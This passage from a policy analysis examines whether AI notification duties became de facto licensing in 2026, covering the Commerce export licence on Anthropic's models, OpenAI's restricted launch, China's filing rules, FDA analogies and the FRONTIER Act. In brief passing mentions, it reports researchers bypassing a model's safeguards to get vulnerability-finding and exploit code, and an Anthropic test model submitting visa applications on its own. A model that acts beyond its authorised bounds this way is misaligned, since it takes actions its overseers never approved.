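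To measure a true base rate, a researcher would have to list every duty to notify the government before acting that existed in, say, 1980, and follow a random sample of them to the present. To find out whether notice duties make approval requirements more likely, the researcher would also need a comparison group of similar products with no notice duty. Some of those products went straight to approval requirements, including American vaccines in 1902, British medicines in 1968 and the riskiest American medical devices in 1976. If products without a notice duty came under approval requirements just as often, even a 31 per cent risk of escalation would be no reason to avoid notice duties.

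## Has notice for AI models already become permission?

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department required a licence before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's AI models. The requirement lasted eighteen days, during which OpenAI also held back the general release of its next model at the government's request. Both companies needed official consent in practice, but the government's power came from export law, and no federal law at the time required developers to notify it about their models. China offers a clearer example of a filing duty that works as approval.

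| Date in 2026 | Event | Could a company release a model without official consent? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Three more developers agree to government testing before release | Yes |
| 2 June | An executive order invites developers to give up to 30 days' early access | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not to foreign nationals, which in practice meant not to anyone |
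| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request | Legally yes, but OpenAI waited |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | Yes, but Commerce can bring it back |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after a reported green light | Disputed |
| 4 August | Officials show companies an unpublished review framework | Apparently yes |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Yes |
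| 3 December | The same companies agree deadlines for carrying it out | Yes |

### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

President Biden created a federal notification duty in October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and how it had performed in safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop a model. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

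The bureau that would have collected the reports also runs export controls, and it imposed the licence seventeen months after the revocation. It did not need the reports to do so, because its licensing power came from a 2018 export statute.

Voluntary testing outlasted the reporting duty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release under 2024 agreements. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an apparently AI-written news report in The Machine Herald.

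By then officials were worried about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities, and the White House began drafting an order in response. In late May it abruptly postponed a version nearly identical to the one Trump later signed, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the signed order asked for 30.

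### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before a public launch. The order set no penalty for developers who declined to take part, and did not specify what would happen if officials disliked what they found.

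The order's disclaimer about licensing covers only the section on frontier models, because it says that "Nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another section preserves any authority that a department already has by law. Commerce could therefore require an export licence ten days later without breaching the order's wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* left out the words "in this section", which made the disclaimer seem broader than it is.

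Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned clients at the time that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become an expected standard, and that companies outside them may face informal pressure. They were describing a gradual process driven partly by competitors' behavior, but the pressure that followed came much faster and from the government.

### Eighteen days under a licence

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

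Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after the release. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

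The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. By Anthropic's own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work.

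Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, which was unprecedented. Kessler told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

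It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. The harder problem is whether answering a user's prompt exports anything. When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology, and the user sees only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But under the bureau's past guidance, potential access alone is not a release. In May 2025, the administration had also rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

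Lutnick loosened the requirement on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. It had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.

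The June letters also covered later releases. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce kept the right to require licences again if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. The emergency measure ended but left new obligations behind, a small example of the ratchet Robert Higgs described.

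### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 26 June the company released the model to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) stated that the company was limiting the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

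Accounts differ on how much control officials had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participating companies and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

CAISI tested the model further over the next twelve days, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) attributed the phrase "green light" to OpenAI as well. Altman described a "collaborative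 back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview.

### A secret framework and a public pledge

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said the White House did not have to "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified. On 4 August, another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported that the framework provided for a 30-day government review before a model's release, according to people briefed on it. The framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excluded models whose weights anyone can download. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook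 private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The most important missing detail is whether a company may launch on day 31 if it has had no reply. In September, 28 organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by ARI (2026), they warned that the framework contained "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". They had not seen the text, so they could not have known this from it, but secrecy makes the fear hard to dispel.

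Later federal steps were lighter. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any.

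In October the task force set up to carry out this policy began work on incident reporting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and assigned the defence official Emil Michael to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The White House said the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

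On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said a committee of independent directors at each company "will aim to" meet by the same date to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

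### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress thinks notice has already become permission, and some of its best evidence comes from officials. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Kessler went further when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. A company that hears this may reasonably doubt that the path is voluntary.

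The Center also argues that the arrangement is worse than an ordinary licence because it has no formal rules. Congress never authorised it, no published standard sets out what a company has to prove, and nothing would stop a president from favouring political friends when choosing who gets early access. The Center accepts, however, that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos.

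Several facts count against calling this a licensing regime. Only one company has needed a licence, for two models, and its other models stayed on sale. OpenAI received a request, not an order. Breaking the accord carries no penalty. The White House insists that developers decide when to release. The one formal restriction came from export law, which predates these AI policies.

The last of these points helps explain where the power came from, but it does not affect whether companies needed permission. Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users without a licence, whatever statute Lutnick relied on. OpenAI's delay also meets the test for informal escalation, because OpenAI linked it to the government's request and a second company had just been through something similar. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated these models between 12 June and 9 July.

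It is less convincing as a description of the months since. A few weeks of improvised decisions about two companies do not amount to a lasting system, and the accord calls for auditors, not consent. From what is publicly known, the August framework seems to fit notice with a power to hold, and that power rests on the threat of another export letter. Launch dates for the models reviewed since August would help show whether the framework has gone further.

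That hold rests on weak legal ground, like the FDA's reading of "equivalent" before 1990, and there is already some pressure for a firmer basis. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on model releases. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked Commerce on 18 June what criteria it would use to lift the requirement and whether any general version would go through public rulemaking. Anthropic objected to the directive but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. An unpredictable informal control can therefore make a formal one more attractive, even to the company it hurt.

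### Did notice cause it?

The notification duties then in force seem to have played no part in the June directive. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic attributed it to a filing under California's SB 53, and federal work on an incident-reporting system began only in October. Advance access to Fable did not lead to the directive either, since officials had helped test the model and let the launch go ahead. They acted on a report about a product already on the market, and export law would have let them do so even if Anthropic had shown them nothing.

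GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the slippery slope. OpenAI voluntarily showed officials the model before launch, and they used what they learned to ask for a smaller release. Without that preview, they would probably have had to act after the release, as they did with Fable. But the threat of an export letter, rather than the notice, made the request hard to refuse.

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing one source, that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may therefore have been willing to accept some limits anyway. But it had planned an open launch, and it accepted a much narrower one two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline.

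The testing agreements probably also made intervention easier. CAISI already had staff who knew how to test frontier models, so the government did not have to build that capacity during a dispute. This is Volokh's argument about cost, but here the effect came through a voluntary programme, and repealing the Biden reporting duty had not prevented it.

### California's move away from SB 1047

California went in the other direction between 2024 and 2025. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could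 have asked a court to stop a violation.

SB 1047 was still not a licensing bill. The developer would have judged the risk itself and could have launched a model without waiting to hear from any official. An early version would have created a state division to receive developers' safety certifications, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

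Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 has no general ban on releasing dangerous models. A legislature can thus respond to the defeat of a strict bill by settling for notice, but this is weak evidence of relaxation because SB 1047 never took effect.

### Filing as approval in China

On paper, China requires a company to assess and file a generative AI service, not to obtain a licence for it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules for recommendation systems. Under those rules, officials have thirty working days to register a complete filing, and the only stated ground for refusal is missing documents. An April 2023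 draft of the Measures required companies to submit the assessment before offering the service, but the final version does not specify this.

Sheehan's study found that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, nevertheless treated the filing as a condition of launch. Baidu had been testing its chatbot Ernie Bot with a limited group since March 2023, and opened it to the public on 31 August, when officials cleared a first group of services.

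Technical requirements published in February 2024 show what they wanted to see. A provider's assessment had to cover the following tests:

- in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable;
- the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer;
- it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.

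In China, the filing includes the model's test results, so officials can treat it as incomplete until the model performs well enough. This resembles the FDA's "incomplete" letters, except that the Chinese filing rules don't expressly allow officials to reject a model for its answers.

The approval requirement applies only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model for research or internal use doesn't have to file it, so the system does not control training as New York's proposed limit on computing power would. Officials have also created a lighter procedure for apps built on an approved model, which usually need only register with a local office.

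By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, up from 302 a year earlier. So completing it has evidently become routine for many companies, although these totals leave out failed filings.

China's algorithm registry probably made this control easier to introduce, since officials could reuse its forms and procedures. But China had made filing a condition of operating online long before the registry existed. Rules from 2000 forbid commercial internet services to operate without a licence and non-commercial ones to operate without a filing. The government also licenses news sites and publishers, so it would probably have demanded control over chatbots even without the registry.

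Chinese companies are also unlikely to beat the regulator in court if it asks for more than the text requires. In the United States, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the export directive eleven days after the Commerce Department issued it.

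## Does frontier AI resemble drugs, devices and chemicals?

People who want the government to approve AI models before release often cite the FDA as an example to follow. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, described a process for releasing new models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

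Whether notice rules for AI will turn into approval rules is a separate question from whether approval would suit AI. Congress made the EPA decide on every new chemical without requiring companies to test them first. Congress also left supplements under a notice rule, although the FDA already knew how to test pills.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for approving frontier AI models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Developers would need a regulator's authorisation before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, officials would list safety requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model only after officials had checked the results. The paper's main arguments for the plan are that developers all build models in similar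 stages, that few models would need review, and that developers know far more about their models' risks than officials do.

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?*, also published in 2024, he and Carson Ezell questioned whether officials could define the product or foresee its harms well enough to run an approval system. *Certified Safe* cites their paper, accepts that it is hard to write a complete list of requirements for risks this new, and therefore puts better tests at the top of its recommendations. The two papers disagree more about how promising approval is than about the state of the science.

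In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) asked whether the technology needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing existed, and whether the government could run each of them. They found that all four lacked agreed standards and that the government would struggle to hire enough experts. Licensing also requires criteria for granting and revoking permission, which officials often need before anyone knows how people will use the model.

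AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It finds that the FDA's methods fit particular applications best, because officials can check whether a product works for its stated purpose. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for the general models underlying those applications. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which defends an approval system, argues that Congress could let agencies adjust the rules as the technology changes, making the system more flexible than older ones.

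### Harm that officials can recognise

Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can detect it with laboratory tests, so a drug reviewer mainly has to estimate how often a new medicine causes it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that AI reviewers lack comparable knowledge of the harms they must assess. In a simple insurance model, the expected loss is the expected number of harmful events multiplied by the average loss from each, and reviewers can't estimate either number for an event nobody has imagined.

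Their remedy is to have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, repeatedly estimate the probability and cost of each. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

The doubt about unforeseeable harm is weaker in late 2026 than in 2024, at least for hacking. *Trust but Verify* records that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The doubt still applies to biological weapons and loss of control, where the worst outcomes remain hypothetical.

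How easily harm can be traced to a particular model depends on who runs the model. A developer that hosts a model has logs, which make an attack easier to trace than the effects of most industrial chemicals. If the attacker uses a modified copy of a public model, there may be no logs, and AI Now Institute warns that causation is already hard to prove when a system combines parts from several sources. Visible harm has therefore not yet influenced AI law as much as thalidomide influenced drug law. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, but a death that investigators could link to a named model would probably create much more pressure to require approval.

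### Tests without an agreed pass mark

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. No comparable theory explains which conditions change an AI model's behaviour, so a good score is a poor guarantee of how the model will behave in untested situations. This weakens the aviation analogy in *Certified Safe*, which relies on the excellent safety record of American airlines.

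Developers also have no common standard for how much risk is acceptable. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, are still at an early stage for frontier AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In July 2026, former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute similarly wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there was "no settled science of frontier assessment".

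Hacking may be an exception because the ability is fairly easy to measure. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a Just Security article, points out that a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and that a model either exploits it or fails to. Officials still have to decide how much ability is too much. The Fable 5 dispute in June was largely about this, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. Guha and colleagues had made a similar argument about biology, finding that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those in a widely reported chatbot experiment. Their comparison is too old to show what a 2026 model adds, but a regulator would still have to assess that.

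Legislators have sometimes supported licensing without a good test. David Cavers doubted that the science of 1933 could support drug licensing, yet the Senate voted for it five years later. AI Now Institute says that much of today's knowledge about how drugs work exists because companies had to produce evidence to enter the market. On this argument, approval could come first and better AI tests would follow. That is plausible, but drug companies could build on an established science of toxicity. Until there was an agreed test for AI, officials would also have wide discretion to refuse or delay approval.

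### Few models, many updates

The FDA and the EPA had hundreds or thousands of notices to review each year, whereas by outside estimates only a handful of AI models exceeded the American computing threshold in May 2026. *Certified Safe* was therefore right that a regulator would face few models. This makes escalation to licensing more practical, because a large caseload was one of the main reasons the FDA exempted so many devices.

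The advantage may not last. Guha and colleagues expected more models to need a licence as developers learned to do more with less computing power. *Certified Safe* concedes that a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 despite being forty times smaller. A fixed threshold would miss such models, and lowering it would bring in many more developers. Each review is also demanding. Testers spent more hours on Fable 5 before its launch than the FDA spent on an average device approval in the 1980s.

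Updates add to the work of licensing AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that a drug usually has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system changes with each new version and behaves differently in different settings. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again.

Medical regulators have partly solved the problem of overseeing products that change after approval. In the European Union and Britain, companies need approval for major changes to a licensed drug but only have to notify officials of minor ones, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which suggests a similar split for AI. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get a planned set of updates approved in advance. Kim (2026) argues that the FDA's test of equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning,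 and that regulating medical AI as a device is a mistake. The agency was still looking for answers in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

Approving each version of a general-purpose model looks impractical if even a regulator that has authorised hundreds of AI devices finds updates difficult. A government could still license the developer instead and supervise its methods, which would cover every update without a new application.

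### Recalls and public weights

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it faster than any drug can be recalled. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers in June, while inspectors in 1937 had to search the country for bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Quick withdrawal reduces the need for advance approval, although it cannot undo an attack or recover information users already have.

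When a regulator can order recalls, a product stays on sale unless officials act, so *Certified Safe* goes too far in calling any such regulator "an approval regulator in all but name". The FDA gained the power to order device recalls in 1990, and most low-risk devices still reach the market without its permission.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that there is also "no company for a supervisor to sit inside". This is a strong reason to review such models before publication, but a licence is least useful against developers who are anonymous or abroad. The federal framework of August 2026 excludes models with downloadable weights, so it covers only the releases that a company can reverse.

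### Danger before release

An unsold medicine in a warehouse does little harm, but a developer can immediately use an unreleased model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. These disclosures would be a fuller form of notice, and developers could include them in the reports on internal use that SB 53 already requires.

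Chemicals are the closest precedent because a company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, not just before selling it. After Merrell distributed thalidomide to doctors as a research drug, drug law expanded to cover the period before sale. An approval rule covering only the release of AI models would leave a similar gap, so concern about internal use tends to support controls on training or on the company itself. Such controls are hard to enforce, and *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among the main obstacles to its own plan.

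Some proposals would require a check before a model helps build its successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

Others openly plan to move from notice to permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar sequence for model releases. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing, which would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had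 proved effective. These plans show that some people do propose approval as a later step, as opponents say, but not that notice causes licensing, since the plans' supporters wanted permission from the start.

### Security powers and foreign rivals

Officials can control AI through existing security laws, whereas Congress had to pass a new law before the FDA could require approval for drugs. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed these security laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and concluded that a complete licensing regime would need new legislation. But they also thought export controls were likely to be used further on AI, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic confirmed this prediction two years later.

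Security concerns also make an open approval process harder to run. Test results may reveal how to carry out an attack, so officials may have to keep them secret. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that an agency with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Foreign competition works against escalation. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, President Trump pulled the May draft of his AI order hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. A Hoover Institution paper argues more generally that no country alone can limit which AI capabilities exist, because dozens of nations develop them. A country can still control its own market, as the United States does with foreign drugs, but this works much better for hosted services than for downloadable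 models.

*Out of Control* reports that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that delays to drugs of this kind caused thousands of deaths a year. Congress still kept the approval rule, so fear of falling behind may do more to prevent AI licensing than to end it.

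### Which way each feature points

| Feature | Drugs, devices and chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, traceable harm | Clear for many drugs and devices, less so for chemicals | Documented for hacking, mostly hypothetical for the worst risks | Unclear; a traceable disaster would make it more likely |
| Accepted safety test | Strong for drugs, weaker for chemicals | Partial, and best for hacking | Somewhat less likely |
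| Number of filings | Hundreds or thousands a year | Few models above the thresholds | More likely |
| Product fixed after review | Mostly | Frequent updates | Less likely for models, more likely for companies |
| Reversible release | Recalls are slow | Fast for hosted models, impossible for public weights | Less likely for hosted models, unclear for public weights |
| Risk before release | Mainly drug trials and chemical production | Internal use of the most capable models | More likely, in the form of controls on training |
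| National-security interest | Minor | Strong | More likely, especially without a new law |
| Foreign competition | Limited | Intense | Less likely |

Four past escalations are too few to show how much each feature matters, so adding up the last column would not produce a forecast. The evidence is especially thin on public weights, since none of the older products could be copied without limit after release. The past cases also cannot show whether security or competition concerns will win out. The White House withdrew a voluntary testing order in May partly to protect American companies from delay, and about three weeks later the Commerce Department took one of those companies' best models off the market.

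## How can an AI notice law be written to last?

A notice law can last in two senses. It can remain a notice law, under which a company may go ahead if officials don't answer. Or it can keep working and keep its political support, even if legislators make it stricter. The supplement law of 1994 has lasted in the first sense, although many companies apparently ignore its notice rule. The drug law of 1938 lost its sixty-day default after 24 years, but the filing system it created is still the basis of American drug regulation.

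The notice rules for clinical trials, mergers and food packaging have arguably lasted in both senses. Officials have a workable way to stop the few filings that worry them, which weakens the argument for making everyone wait for approval. Officials couldn't stop pesticide filings before 1964 and could rarely use their power to stop chemical filings, and Congress replaced both rules. Drugs are an exception, because the FDA could easily hold a drug before 1962 and Congress still replaced that rule. A usable power to stop filings therefore seems to help a notice law survive but doesn't guarantee that it will.

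### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Some of the July wording may change, because Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

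| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and file a disclosure statement every year, and report on risks from internal use every three months |
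| Very large | Also has over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

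The verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would report at least every six months on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was fixing any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the fixes, though release would not depend on that opinion.

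The bill would create much of what an approval system needs, including a standard for judging models, trained examiners, a register and a power to stop a release. A later Congress could turn it into an approval law by adding a few words that require developers to wait for a favourable opinion before release.

### Silence and the clock

A notice law could let developers publish their reports at launch, with no waiting period for officials to pause. This is the simplest way to keep the law from gradually turning into an approval requirement. But officials might then first learn about a dangerous model on the day it goes on sale.

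If legislators did add a waiting period, the rules for pausing it would matter as much as its length. The FDA restarted its sixty-day wait each time it sent a letter calling a filing "incomplete", and some chemical reviews stayed suspended for years with the companies' consent. Merger officials can normally extend the wait only once.

An AI law could similarly allow one pause in the waiting period, only for items that the statute lists, and cap the total wait. It could also state that the developer may release the model once that time has passed. Some developers would still agree to wait longer, as merging companies do. No wording can prevent that, but a duty to publish such agreements would show how common they were.

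### Where officials could add conditions

Under the July text, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing it, although the requirement, like New York's, is worded like a licence. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which might force an unregistered developer to stop operating. To prevent officials from using the form as the FDA used its letters, Congress could specify that a statement takes effect on receipt if it contains the listed items.

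The rules on safety frameworks give officials more discretion. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which cover how a developer decides whether to release a model, and developers must then follow their own frameworks. If officials required every framework to rule out a release until the verifier had given a favourable opinion, very large developers would need a private examiner's consent, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that requirement. A court might reject such a rule, because the bill asks only for "information relating to how" developers make these decisions. Still, this looks like the easiest way for the bill to lead to an approval requirement without another vote in Congress. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence that forbids rules making release depend on anyone's consent.

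Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Verifiers' reports would be public, apart from redactions, so a developer might delay a launch to avoid a bad report. That would be informal escalation through a private firm, and observers could not tell the reason for the delay from launch dates alone.

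### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

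Suppose the bill had become law and the Secretary ordered Northlight to stop selling Heron on Monday 3 May 2027.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 May | The provisional order takes effect when Northlight receives it |
| 10 | 13 May | Northlight requests a hearing on the last day allowed |
| 40 | 12 June | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 44 | 16 June | The Secretary issues a final order |
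| 45 | 17 June | The provisional order would have lapsed if no final order had replaced it |
| 134 | 14 September | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 224 | 13 December | A 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

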